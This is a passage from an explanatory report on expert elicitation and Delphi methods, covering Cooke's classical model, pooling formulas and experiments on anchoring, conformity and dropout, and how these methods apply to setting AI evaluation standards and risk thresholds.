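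The method also depends on the evidence available to the panellists. Fitch and colleagues cite an American study in which three separate panels agreed with each other less about hysterectomy than three similar panels did about heart procedures, for which the evidence was much stronger. Many questions in AI evaluation have even less evidence, so a second panel might well classify the same cases differently.

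Examination boards already have a test and need to set a pass mark. In the Angoff method, named after the psychometrician William Angoff, judges imagine a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. For each question, every judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The sum of a judge's probabilities is the score that judge expects the candidate to get, and the pass mark is the average of these scores across judges.

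Suppose a test has four questions. One judge gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 2.4. Two other judges' totals are 3.0 and 2.1. The pass mark is the average of the three totals, (2.4 + 3.0 + 2.1)/3 = 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. Many boards add a discussion and a second round, in which judges may see how real candidates performed.

Judges may find it hard to picture a borderline candidate when the candidate is an AI system. Teachers have met many students who only just passed, but nobody has comparable experience of barely acceptable chatbots, and a model may fail questions that people find easy and pass ones they find hard. The method also requires a value judgement about what is "acceptable". Judges should agree on a written description of the borderline system before estimating anything, because otherwise the average mixes different ideas of what the test is for.

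### Methods for estimating uncertain quantities

Some standards depend on an unknown number, such as the probability that a model will help someone carry out an attack. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) distinguishes two ways of combining experts' estimates of such numbers. Organisers can combine separate estimates with a formula, or the experts can meet and agree on a joint answer. A formula prevents dominant experts from swaying their colleagues, but when it is used alone, the experts never hear each other's arguments.

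The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") tries to get both benefits. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains it for scientists who advise on conservation. Each expert first answers alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The experts then see the group's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. Each then privately makes a second estimate, and the organisers average these. The experts can question each other directly, unlike in most Delphi panels, but they don't have to agree.

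*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol remotely in a natural resource management study. The pooled estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, which is more than the error identity guarantees. Discussion removed ambiguities in the questions and improved the estimates further.

The Sheffield framework, SHELF, goes further and asks the experts for one joint answer. O'Hagan, one of its developers, recommends four to eight experts, who receive training and a dossier of all the relevant evidence. Each expert privately writes down a range wide enough that they would be very surprised if the true value fell outside it. Each then gives a median and two quartiles, which divide the possible values into four equally likely parts. The facilitator reveals everyone's answers and leads a discussion.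 The experts then agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing it all, and the facilitator fits a probability distribution to their joint answer.

This last question is clever because experts can answer it without abandoning their own views. O'Hagan reports that, in his experience, groups have always agreed on an answer. That is a reason for caution as well as confidence, because if groups always agree, readers can't tell from the agreement when the experts' own views are too far apart for a joint answer to mean much. The individual estimates from the first round should therefore appear alongside the joint one.

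O'Hagan's own example shows how much depends on the facilitator. Five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people in the UK aged 85 and over would change by 2035. They agreed on a probability of 0.2 that it would rise by more than 4%, although four of them had individually put the probability at 0.25 or higher. O'Hagan, who was facilitating, questioned the figure and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but the written record left this out. He concedes that readers will rightly wonder whether the result is defensible.

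### Pooling formulas

Organisers who prefer a formula can choose linear or logarithmic pooling. Linear pooling takes an ordinary average of the experts' probabilities, with or without weights. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose one expert gives a 1% probability that a model will enable a serious cyberattack within a year, and another gives 50%. Linear pooling gives 25.5%. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean for each outcome, which is √(0.01 × 0.50) = 0.071 for an attack and √(0.99 × 0.50) = 0.704 for no attack, then rescales these to about 9% and 91%. A developer that has promised to withhold any model with a risk above 10% could release this one under logarithmic pooling but not under linear pooling.

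Neither linear nor logarithmic pooling is right in general. Linear pooling keeps more of the disagreement, so a single alarmed expert has a large effect. Logarithmic pooling gives more weight to confident estimates near 0 or 1, and an expert who answers exactly 0 forces the group's answer to 0. Its defenders favour it because the result is the same whether experts update on new shared evidence before or after pooling. For a safety threshold, it seems unwise to let one very confident expert cancel everyone else's concern, so linear pooling is usually the better default. Organisers should choose the formula before they see the estimates.

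A third option, averaging the ends of the experts' ranges, can be badly misleading. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives an example in which one expert is 90% confident that a percentage lies between 5 and 25, and another is 90% confident that it lies between 40 and 60. Averaging the ends gives a range of 22.5 to 42.5, most of which both experts consider unlikely. Linear pooling of the two distributions gives a range of roughly 6 to 59, which shows how little the experts jointly know. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reproduces a test of averaging the ends on 33 studies. In 18 of them, a standard statistical test rejected the averaged ranges because they fitted the true values so badly.

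### Cooke's classical model

All of these formulas can give some experts more weight than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, devised the best-known way of choosing the weights, which he called the classical model. It gives more weight to experts who have judged their own uncertainty accurately on similar questions.

Organisers first write "seed" questions from the experts' field. They know the true answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Working alone, each expert then gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question and every question of real interest. These are the values that the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below an expert's lowest value, 45% between the lowest and the median, 45% between the median and the highest, and 5%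 above the highest.

The calibration score measures how well the expert's record fits this pattern. If s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares of true values in the four intervals, p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares and M is the number of seed questions, the organisers calculate

2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

This is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this bad by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score I measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one, so narrow ranges score higher. The weight of expert i is

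wᵢ = CᵢIᵢ1(Cᵢ ≥ α) / Σⱼ CⱼIⱼ1(Cⱼ ≥ α)

The term 1(Cᵢ ≥ α) is 1 if the expert's calibration reaches a cut-off α and 0 otherwise, so poorly calibrated experts get no weight. Analysts usually optimise the cut-off using the seed questions, then apply the weights in a linear pool.

The table shows three experts who answered ten seed questions, with invented information scores and a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | C | I | C × I | Weight |
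|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.415 | 52% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.390 | 48% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them. Even without a cut-off, C would get less than 1% of the weight. The method's main attraction is that it gives so little weight to someone like C, who might have been the most persuasive person in an ordinary meeting. Poor calibration is also common. Hanea and Nane show that 73% of 322 experts in older studies scored below 0.05, and Colson and Cooke report elsewhere that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate.

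The difference between A and B is much less meaningful. Hanea and Nane constructed two experts with these counts, who gave the same 5th and 95th percentiles. B's medians were exactly right on four questions, but the method counts an exact match as falling below the median, so B's calibration score dropped to 0.39. With equal information scores, A would get more than twice B's weight even though A's medians were worse. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between reasonably good scores, but the weighting formula still uses those differences.

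They also recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop of a day or more, up from the eight to ten advised earlier. Even 15 may provide less information than they seem to, because the test assumes that the answers are independent, and an expert who misjudges a benchmark will probably get all the seed questions about it wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

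### Do Cooke's weights beat equal weights?

Equal weights are the obvious alternative because they need no seed questions and add no uncertainty of their own. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of the first 45 professional studies to use the classical model. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison favoured Cooke's method, because it used the same seed questions that had set the weights and scored the results by the same product of calibration and information.

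Cross-validation deals with the second problem by using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and averaging the results over every possible split. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. When the same questions were used to set and test the weights, Cooke's weights did better in 32.

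The 26 wins still depend on the scoring rule, which multiplies statistical accuracy by information. On the held-out questions, Cooke's weights had only about 75% of the statistical accuracy of equal weights but about twice the information, so their combined score was around 1.5 times as high. They won because their distributions were narrower, although somewhat less well calibrated. Colson and Cooke reply that accuracy scores often differ between experts by factors of thousands, which makes a drop from 0.6 to 0.5 trivial. That is a fair point about the scale, but a developer setting a safety threshold may care more about whether the truth lies inside the range than about how narrow the range is, and equal weights did slightly better on that.

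The tests are also small. A study with ten seed questions leaves only two for testing at each split, which is hardly enough to tell whether a distribution is well calibrated.

Earlier cross-validations conflicted. Robert Clemen found that Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. All three researchers removed one seed question at a time. Cooke argues that this is biased against his method, because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong.

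He illustrates this with a coin that lands heads as often as tails. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, so a rule that weights experts by their records treats them equally and predicts 0.5. If the analyst holds out one tail as the test, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's. The combined prediction for heads then rises to 0.68, which leaves only 0.32 for the held-out tail. Holding out larger groups of questions reduces this bias, so the later results deserve more weight than the earlier ones.

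Another objection to all these tests, as O'Hagan points out, is that they check predictions for seed questions, not for the quantities organisers wanted to know. He also doubts that people can judge the 5th and 95th percentiles. In a small experiment on one of his courses, participants' upper limits for the length of a taxi journey averaged about 90 minutes, whether he had asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. Cooke and O'Hagan both have a stake in the dispute, since Cooke invented one method and O'Hagan helped to develop its main rival. O'Hagan thinks no existing experiment shows which protocol is best.

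The advantage of Cooke's weights probably depends on how much the experts vary in quality. Hanea and Nane accept that equal weights often do well when organisers only want a best estimate, and recommend them when every expert is badly calibrated. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found a similar pattern with language models in place of experts. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and Cooke's weights helped most when some were unreliable. Organisers who can obtain good seed questions should publish both the equally weighted and the Cooke-weighted results, because a large gap between them shows that the answer depends on which experts are trusted most.

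### Which method suits which standard

The choice of method should follow from what the experts have to judge.

| Standard | What experts judge | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist or reporting template | Which practices belong on the list | Nominal group technique to collect items, then Delphi to rate them |
| Answer key | Which answer the evidence supports | Evidence review, then RAND/UCLA ratings for disputed cases |
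| Rubric | Whether a kind of answer is acceptable in a given situation | RAND/UCLA method |
| Severity scale | How bad each kind of failure is | RAND/UCLA method for the levels, IDEA for the likelihood of harm |
| Pass mark on an existing test | How a barely acceptable system would score | Angoff method |
| Risk threshold | How likely a harm is, and how much of it is tolerable | IDEA, SHELF or Cooke's model for the likelihood only |

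Delphi is still the natural choice for checklists because it can include many people in many places, and because a practice that most of them find useful is worth listing even if a few don't. Raters often disagree because they imagine different users, so rubrics benefit more from a meeting. Rubric writers can also use the RAND/UCLA category of "uncertain" for a criterion like the psychiatrists' disclaimer, leaving it out of the total score and reporting it separately.

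Thresholds need the most care because they contain both kinds of judgement. Cooke's model is attractive for the factual part because AI testing can supply good seed questions. For example, experts could predict what share of 500 test conversations will contain a dangerous reply, and the organisers would know the answer within weeks. But Hanea and Nane warn that skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. Someone who predicts test results well may have no special insight into how criminals will use a model. SHELF or IDEA is safer when the seed questions are only loosely related to the risk. None of these three methods can determine how much risk is tolerable. A policy Delphi can set out the competing positions, but the decision belongs to a developer or regulator who can be held responsible for it.

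## Controlled experiments on anchoring, conformity and false consensus

Tests of Delphi's accuracy mostly use factual questions, because experimenters need to know the right answer to tell whether feedback makes a panel more accurate or only more uniform. Without a right answer, they can still measure how much the organisers' choices change the ratings, which matters just as much to anyone who relies on a panel's standard.

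### Accuracy on factual questions

Dalkey ran extensive tests at RAND in 1968. He paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate almanac figures, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. They answered in groups of 11 to 30, saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers, and answered again. The spread of answers shrank, and the group median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. If feedback were as likely to harm as to help, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. But the improvement was small, and Dalkey conceded that it was not particularly impressive.

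Some of the gain might have come from thinking again rather than from the feedback. Dalkey therefore had two groups answer again without feedback. One group's median improved on nine of 20 questions and got worse on nine, and the other's improved on four and got worse on seven. A group that did receive feedback improved on eight and got worse on five. Dalkey took this as clear evidence for feedback, but differences of this size on 20 questions could easily be luck. In their 2001 chapter, Rowe and Wright cite two studies from the 1980s in which feedback made panels no more accurate, or even less accurate, than panels that simply answered again. They suspect that the feedback contained too little information, since experimenters usually supplied a mean or median without any reasons.

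Dalkey also compared Delphi with ordinary discussion. Two groups of five graduate students answered 20 questions, using each method for half. The Delphi median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on seven, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 23 people went through a Delphi round, which improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. They then discussed the questions in threes and answered again. This improved nine medians and worsened eight, so the discussion brought almost no net improvement.

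Dalkey describes a doctoral experiment by Campbell that produced a much larger gap. Graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and the groups that could work however they liked were more accurate on two. When the Delphi groups later met to agree on joint answers, they made seven of nine forecasts worse. The other groups improved six of nine when they met, perhaps because they had more room to improve.

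In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright counted the results of studies that compared Delphi with ordinary discussion groups and with "statistical groups", in which organisers average the answers of people who never interact. Delphi did better than statistical groups in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, also with two ties, although their 2001 chapter counts only one tie.

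If Delphi and simple averaging were equally good, there would be less than a 1% chance of Delphi winning at least 12 of the 14 studies that had a winner. The equivalent figure for discussion groups is about 11%, so the evidence that Delphi beats a meeting is weaker than the evidence that it beats averaging, even though Rowe and Wright think its advantage over meetings is larger. Counting wins also ignores the size of each study and the margin of victory. Most of the laboratory versions were much simpler than the original method, so the count covers a family of procedures more than a single one.

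The tally provides little evidence on how Delphi compares with its closest alternatives. Two studies in the 2001 chapter found the nominal group technique more accurate than Delphi, three found no notable difference and one favoured Delphi. An organiser choosing between the two can reasonably decide on cost and convenience.

### Why the group's answer moves

Dalkey divided his students into "holdouts", who kept their first answers, and "swingers", who changed them. The holdouts tended to be more accurate to begin with. Since the swingers mostly moved towards the middle of the group, the group's average shifted towards the holdouts' answers, and so towards the correct one.

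Suppose the true answer is 100. Five holdouts average 110 and five swingers average 190, so the whole group averages 150. If the holdouts keep their answers and the swingers move halfway to the group average, the swingers average 170 and the group averages 140. The error has fallen from 50 to 40, although no one has learned a new fact. But if the holdouts average 190 and the swingers 110, the same process raises the group's average to 160 and its error to 60.

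On this account, feedback therefore helps when the stubborn people are also the well-informed ones. That assumption is plausible for students guessing about telephones, whose only reason to defend a number is that they know something. It is less safe for a panel on AI standards, where a panellist may refuse to move because of an employer's position or a published paper, and the rest of the panel will still drift towards that person.

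This account doesn't explain why the median itself moves, since a median changes only if somebody crosses it, not if people merely move closer to it. Dalkey found that answers far from the median changed most, but among answers equally far from it, those further from the truth changed more. He described this as two forces acting on each person, a strong pull towards the median and a much weaker one towards the truth. He couldn't say how people who didn't know the answer sensed which direction it was in.

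The strong pull makes agreement a less reliable sign of accuracy. In the first round, questions with a wider spread of answers had larger average errors, so agreement was some evidence of accuracy. After feedback, the spread fell by much more than the error. For a given spread, the group was further from the truth in the second round than in the first, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. Organisers should therefore publish the first-round distribution as well as the last one, because agreement is better evidence when experts reach it before seeing each other's answers.

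Errors were also smaller on questions where the group's average self-rating of competence was high, although the students who rated themselves as more competent on a question were not more accurate as a subgroup. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, had eight groups of about 20 people make short-range predictions. The spread of answers and the average self-rating both tracked accuracy more closely for predictions than for almanac questions. A panel estimating an AI risk could report both measures as a rough guide to which of its estimates are least reliable.

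### Anchoring and doctored feedback

Anchoring is the tendency of a number or answer seen first to pull later judgements towards it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, showed that even an irrelevant number can have this effect. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

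A panel's median is much more informative than a number from a spun wheel, so moving towards it can be sensible. Some organisers have reported false results to find out how far people will follow the median. Cyphert and Gant (1971), in *The Delphi Technique*, did this in a survey of several hundred people about goals for a school of education in Virginia. They reported that one goal had scored highly when respondents had actually rated it below average, and in the next round its rating rose well above average.

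Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, tried the same thing on 21 people in a transport planning class. The participants rated nine goals for a proposed road link on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the organisers gave accurate feedback on eight goals, but for the goal of minimising costs they showed a false distribution with a lower average. They chose this goal because the class already seemed to agree about it. Several participants lowered their ratings in the second round. The class then saw the true distribution of its second-round ratings. Scheibe and colleagues report that in the third round the ratings rose most of the way back but stayed slightly lower permanently.

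Their own figures suggest that the return was less complete than that. They measured change between rounds by the smallest share of the panel that would have to change its ratings to turn one distribution into the next. For the doctored goal, this was 38% between the first and second rounds and 14% between the second and third. No other goal reached 30% between the first two rounds. A 14% change can reverse at most 14 points of the earlier 38%, so the third distribution must still differ from the first by at least 24%, or about five of the 21 participants. These percentages are imprecise because the experiment was small, with one doctored goal and three rounds of rating in a single two-hour session.

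*The statistical manipulation of Delphi statements* reports two studies in which organisers gave officers manipulated statistics and largely succeeded in steering them to a chosen value, especially when they added rounds. The manipulation also affected how far answers converged and how stable they were. This is a problem for the stability tests described earlier, because a panel can settle on a number that the organisers invented.

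These results don't prove that the panellists were irrational, because someone who trusts the organisers has good reason to take a reported average seriously. Either way, the concern for users of a standard is that whoever writes the feedback can change the result, possibly by accident, for example by summarising comments carelessly.

The usual remedy is to have panellists make private estimates before they see anyone else's. This protects the first round as long as the questionnaire doesn't contain an anchor. A question such as "Should the maximum acceptable failure rate be above or below 1%?" can anchor answers to 1%, because it has the same form as Tversky and Kahneman's question. Organisers who need a threshold should ask for a number and withhold their own proposal until everyone has answered.

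Private estimates do not prevent anchoring in the second round, because the group's median becomes the anchor. Dalkey suggested hiding the median and telling each person only where their answer ranked in the group. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran tested this on 20 general knowledge questions in *The Delphi Method, IV* (1970) and found no improvement over the usual feedback of median and quartiles. Accuracy rose significantly when they kept the usual feedback and added a relevant fact.

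Organisers can also have an outsider check the feedback against the raw ratings before it goes out. This check doesn't need an experiment to justify it, because it would catch the kind of distortion that Cyphert and Gant introduced on purpose.

### Conformity

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate geographical facts and crime statistics. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, some students saw nothing, some saw the average of their group of 12 and some saw all the individual answers. When students saw other people's answers, their estimates became much more similar and they became more confident, but the group's collective answer did not become significantly more accurate.

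The students' estimates did end up closer to the truth on average. By the identity in the previous section, if the variance of the estimates falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual's squared error must fall. But an organiser who already planned to average the answers would have gained nothing from the extra rounds, and the narrow range at the end would have been a false sign of certainty.

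Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) replied in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that the effect depends on who sees whose answers. They had 1,360 people answer estimation questions online. In decentralised networks, each person saw the answers of the same number of others. In centralised networks, one central person had far more influence because everyone saw their answer. The average estimate in the decentralised networks became more accurate as people revised, even though the answers became more similar. In the centralised networks, the group moved towards the central person's answer, and its error was more likely to grow. People with accurate first answers revised less than others, much like Dalkey's holdouts.

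A Delphi median resembles the decentralised network, since every panellist's answer counts equally. Written comments can make influence unequal again. If the organisers circulate one long, eloquent comment and shorten the others to a line each, its writer becomes something like the central person. Becker and colleagues give organisers a reason to keep influence equal, but they don't show that a panel of 20 will always become more accurate, because that still depends on accurate people revising their answers less than others do.

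Organisers often try to limit conformity by showing reasons alongside the numbers. When Dalkey first tested this, he asked students whose answers fell outside the middle half of the group to explain themselves, then circulated the explanations. This did not improve accuracy compared with a group that saw only numbers. Rowe and Wright (1996) compared a panel that received no feedback, one that received means and medians, and one that received reasons without any averages. Here, by contrast, the panel given reasons improved most in accuracy. Its members changed their forecasts less often than the others did, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. People who saw only averages made larger changes, which did not tend towards the right answer.

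These results are compatible if reasons help only when they contain information. Dalkey's students probably knew very little about African telephones, so their explanations only added more opinions, as he suspected. His later success with a relevant fact fits this reading. On an AI panel, "a benchmark's published questions turned up in training data" is a useful reason to oppose publishing test prompts, while "transparency is important" gives the other panellists almost no information. Organisers should ask for evidence or a concrete case. Rowe and Wright tentatively suggest collecting reasons from everyone, since people who give the same number may have different grounds for it.

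Reasons may have drawbacks that short laboratory tasks don't reveal, such as the time panellists need to read them. *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* reports an experiment inside a real Delphi that compared how two kinds of feedback affected dropout, changes of opinion and agreement. Its subtitle describes the outcome as "mixed messages".

### Two meanings of false consensus

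The false-consensus effect is an individual's tendency to overestimate how many other people share their view. Ross, Greene and House (1977) named it in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. In their best-known study, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of their fellow students would also agree, while those who refused thought that only 33% would.

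The two estimates are 29 percentage points apart, so at least one group was badly wrong. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later objected that using your own choice as evidence about other people is reasonable when you know little else about them. That seems right, but panellists from a single company or research field draw on a particularly unrepresentative sample of opinion. A safety researcher may believe that everybody wants models tested for deception before release, and vote on the wording without defending the principle.

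Accurate feedback is the obvious remedy for false consensus, because it shows panellists what the others think. Organisers can also measure false consensus with little effort by asking each panellist, in the first round, to predict how the rest of the panel will answer. Large errors in these predictions would show which items need an explanation of the opposing view.

Spurious consensus is a fault in the panel's result, where the ratings agree because of pressure, dropout, vague wording or a lenient rule. It can occur even when all the panel members know that the others disagree. People who feel isolated may be the most likely to give way.

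Scheibe and colleagues found some signs of this when they asked participants about the experience at the end of their Delphi. Those who had moved closest to the most common rating were less satisfied with the results and reported more difficulty in exchanging ideas through the feedback. They warn that participants in an anonymous survey may "capitulate, but only on paper", and later reject a plan based on their own ratings. The correlations come from one class of 21 people. Unhappy participants may also have conformed because they had stopped caring, though the usual consensus rule would still count them as supporters.

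Feedback that corrects the false-consensus effect may therefore increase spurious consensus. A panellist who learns that 85% of the panel disagrees will no longer overestimate support for their own view, but may feel some pressure to join the majority. Anonymity reduces that pressure but evidently doesn't remove it, since the people who followed the doctored feedback were also answering anonymously.

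Publishing minority views is the most direct remedy for spurious consensus, though the case for it is based more on logic than on experiments. Readers who see the whole distribution and the dissenters' reasons cannot mistake a split for agreement, and panellists who know their objections will be published have less reason to abandon them. Scheibe and colleagues also support the practice on statistical grounds, arguing that because Delphi tends to pull opinions together, ratings that stay in two clusters after several rounds deserve special attention.

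### Trials inside real Delphi surveys

Most of the experiments so far used students or invented tasks, but health researchers have randomly assigned real panellists to different versions of a working Delphi. They usually do this while developing a core outcome set, a list of the results that every trial of treatments for a condition should measure. Choosing those results is much like deciding what belongs on a checklist for AI evaluation. The panellists include both professionals and patients, who will be affected by the choices.

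*Three Nested Randomized Controlled Trials of Peer-Only or Multiple Stakeholder Group Feedback Within Delphi Surveys* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) compared two kinds of feedback. After the first round, half of the panellists saw only their own group's ratings, and the other half saw the patients' and the professionals' ratings, shown separately. The kind of feedback did not affect how often people changed their ratings or by how much, but 3% to 22% of items, depending on the survey, were kept under one kind and dropped under the other. Patients and professionals agreed on 74% to 94% of items when they saw both groups' ratings, compared with 65% to 82% when they saw only their own group's.

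For most standards, organisers should probably show panellists every group's ratings, because those who see only their own group's ratings may go on believing that everyone agrees with them. But it is unclear from the trials whether the extra agreement came from understanding or from deference, for instance from patients who assumed that surgeons knew better. Organisers could check which groups changed their ratings. If regulators and users changed theirs and developers did not, the higher level of agreement is not obviously an improvement.

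The benefit also depends on how much panelists disagree at the start. MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues (2018) compared three kinds of feedback in a Delphi on prostate cancer, where initial agreement was high, and found no evidence of a difference between them. Panels on AI standards seem unlikely to start from high agreement if they include people with opposed interests.

The order of the questions can change which items a panel agrees on. In *Impact of Question Order on Prioritisation of Outcomes in the Development of a Core Outcome Set* (2018), Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues report a trial with 116 patients and 71 professionals in a Delphi on surgery for oesophageal cancer. Everyone rated the same 68 items, but some saw clinical outcomes such as complications first, while others started with outcomes that patients report themselves, such as tiredness. Patients rated more of the patient-reported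 outcomes as essential when these came last. Among patients, 18 items passed in one order but not the other, and among professionals 20 did. Some of these differences would arise by chance between any two halves of a panel, because an item close to the cut-off can fall on either side of it. Organisers can randomise the order for each panellist, which won't remove the effect from any individual's answers but will stop it from favouring the same items across the panel.

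The rating scale also affects the result. De Meyer, Kottner and colleagues (2019), in *Delphi Procedure in Core Outcome Set Development*, randomly gave 57 panellists either a three-point or a nine-point scale for the same 58 outcomes. Panellists using the nine-point scale rated 24 outcomes as critical, compared with 13 for those using the three-point scale. On the nine-point scale, a mildly favourable panellist can choose a 7, which counts as "critical", without giving the outcome the highest score. Neither count is the correct one, and an organiser who wants a long checklist can get it by choosing the nine-point scale.

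### Who drops out

The invented panel described earlier reached 82% support when its three opponents left, and something similar may happen in real panels. Michael Bardecki reported in 1984 that people with extreme views were more likely to leave a Delphi than people close to the group's average, though his finding is old and he gave few details of the study. Rowe and Wright leave open whether the panellists who leave are the least accurate or simply the busiest and most impatient. Losing the least accurate people would help a factual forecast, but if dissenters leave a panel that is setting a standard, the remaining members answer on behalf of people who no longer support it.

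Organisers can check for this by comparing the first-round ratings of people who left with those of people who stayed. They can also calculate how much the missing answers could matter. If 100 experts start, 70 finish, and 56 of those 70 support an item, the report would normally give 80% support. Support among the original panel would be 56% if all 30 missing experts opposed the item, and 86% if they all supported it. The lower figure is deliberately pessimistic, but readers can see from the range how much of the consensus depends on an assumption about the experts who left.

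A better remedy is to keep inviting people who miss a round. Many organisers drop anyone who misses one questionnaire. Boel, Navarro-Compán and colleagues (2021) tested this policy in *Two Different Invitation Approaches for Consecutive Rounds of a Delphi Survey Led to Comparable Final Outcome*. They randomly divided 376 patients and experts on a form of spinal arthritis into two groups. One group received every questionnaire, while members of the other received the next one only if they had answered the last. The overall response rate was 61% in the first group and 46% in the second. Both groups chose the same four items as most important, so the stricter policy did little visible harm in this case. Still, inviting everybody takes almost no extra effort and guards against losing dissenters.

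Rowe and Wright cite one study in which accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and another in which quality rose until the fourth. They consider three structured rounds generally enough. Each extra round gives people another chance to drop out and another push towards the median, so organisers need a specific reason for a fourth, such as a reworded item that nobody has yet rated.

### Sackman's attack and the replies

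*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), published by RAND, where the method originated, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Sackman wanted researchers to replace it with rigorous questionnaire methods and to stop using it until experiments had established its principles, except perhaps as an informal exercise for generating ideas.

The book version, *Delphi Critique*, summarises his case. He argued that organisers chose their "experts" in ways nobody could replicate, and that the opinions of experts and laypeople were usually indistinguishable anyway. Vague questions produced ambiguous results, he said, and panellists made snap judgements on complex issues, so their agreement reflected "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also objected that there were hundreds of Delphi studies but almost no critical literature on whether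 the method worked.

Peter Goldschmidt replied in 1975 that many Delphi studies were indeed poor, but that Sackman had confused bad applications with a bad method. He had a point, since nothing in the method requires an organiser to write vague questions. But defenders could dismiss any failed study this way, and then successful studies shouldn't count as evidence for the method either.

Joseph Coates gave a different answer in *In Defense of Delphi* (1975), arguing that Sackman had missed the point by judging Delphi as a measurement method. Coates valued it for making people think carefully about problems that couldn't be solved in a better way. This is a reasonable defence of a policy Delphi, but it doesn't help someone who wants to put "80% of experts agreed" at the top of a standard, because that person is claiming to have measured something.

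Later evidence supports some of Sackman's charges and weakens others. The doctored feedback experiments show that group suggestion is real, and the trials of item order and rating scales show that results depend on details many organisers still choose casually. Accuracy in the 1999 tally was better than he would have predicted, although simple averaging provides much of the benefit. His claim about experts and laypeople is hard to assess in general. If it held for AI evaluation, organisers would have no reason to pay for experts, but testing it would require comparing the two groups on questions with known answers.

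Sackman also demanded that organisers check Delphi results against independent external criteria. They can do this for a forecast, but no external criterion exists for a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, so his preferred questionnaires would fail the same test.

### From students guessing facts to experts setting standards

Dalkey was careful not to generalise too far from his results. For example, his students were most accurate when they had about 30 seconds to answer a question, and did worse with one or two minutes. He warned that this gave no indication of the best time for more complex estimates or for absorbing new information. The finding therefore can't be used to set how long a panel should spend deciding when a developer should withhold a model.

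Knowledge probably changes how people respond to feedback. Someone who doesn't know how wide Jupiter is has little reason to keep a first guess, and may sensibly move to the group's average. An expert should need a better reason to move. Rowe and Wright describe a study in which computing staff and naval personnel answered factual questions. Over the rounds, they became more accurate on questions from their own field and less accurate on others. In another study, students improved their forecasts more for a football match they knew a lot about than for one they knew little about. Experiments with uninformed students may therefore underestimate what Delphi can do for experts on factual questions.

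In other ways, using students may make the method look safer than it is. Students have no employer with an interest in the answer and no reputation to protect, and they will never have to follow the rule they are voting on. Those who held out did so only because they were confident in their own knowledge. An AI panel may include people whose companies would have to delay a product if a strict threshold passed, and no almanac experiment tests how feedback affects them.

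The largest gap concerns values. Dalkey noted some evidence that people hardly converge when they are expressing personal values, as in "this is how I feel about this question". Yet the participants in Virginia and in the transport planning class changed their ratings of goals. This may be because people treat a question about what an organisation should do as partly factual, and look to others for the answer. If so, "How important is it to you that chatbots carry a disclaimer?" may get more independent answers than "Is a disclaimer essential?"

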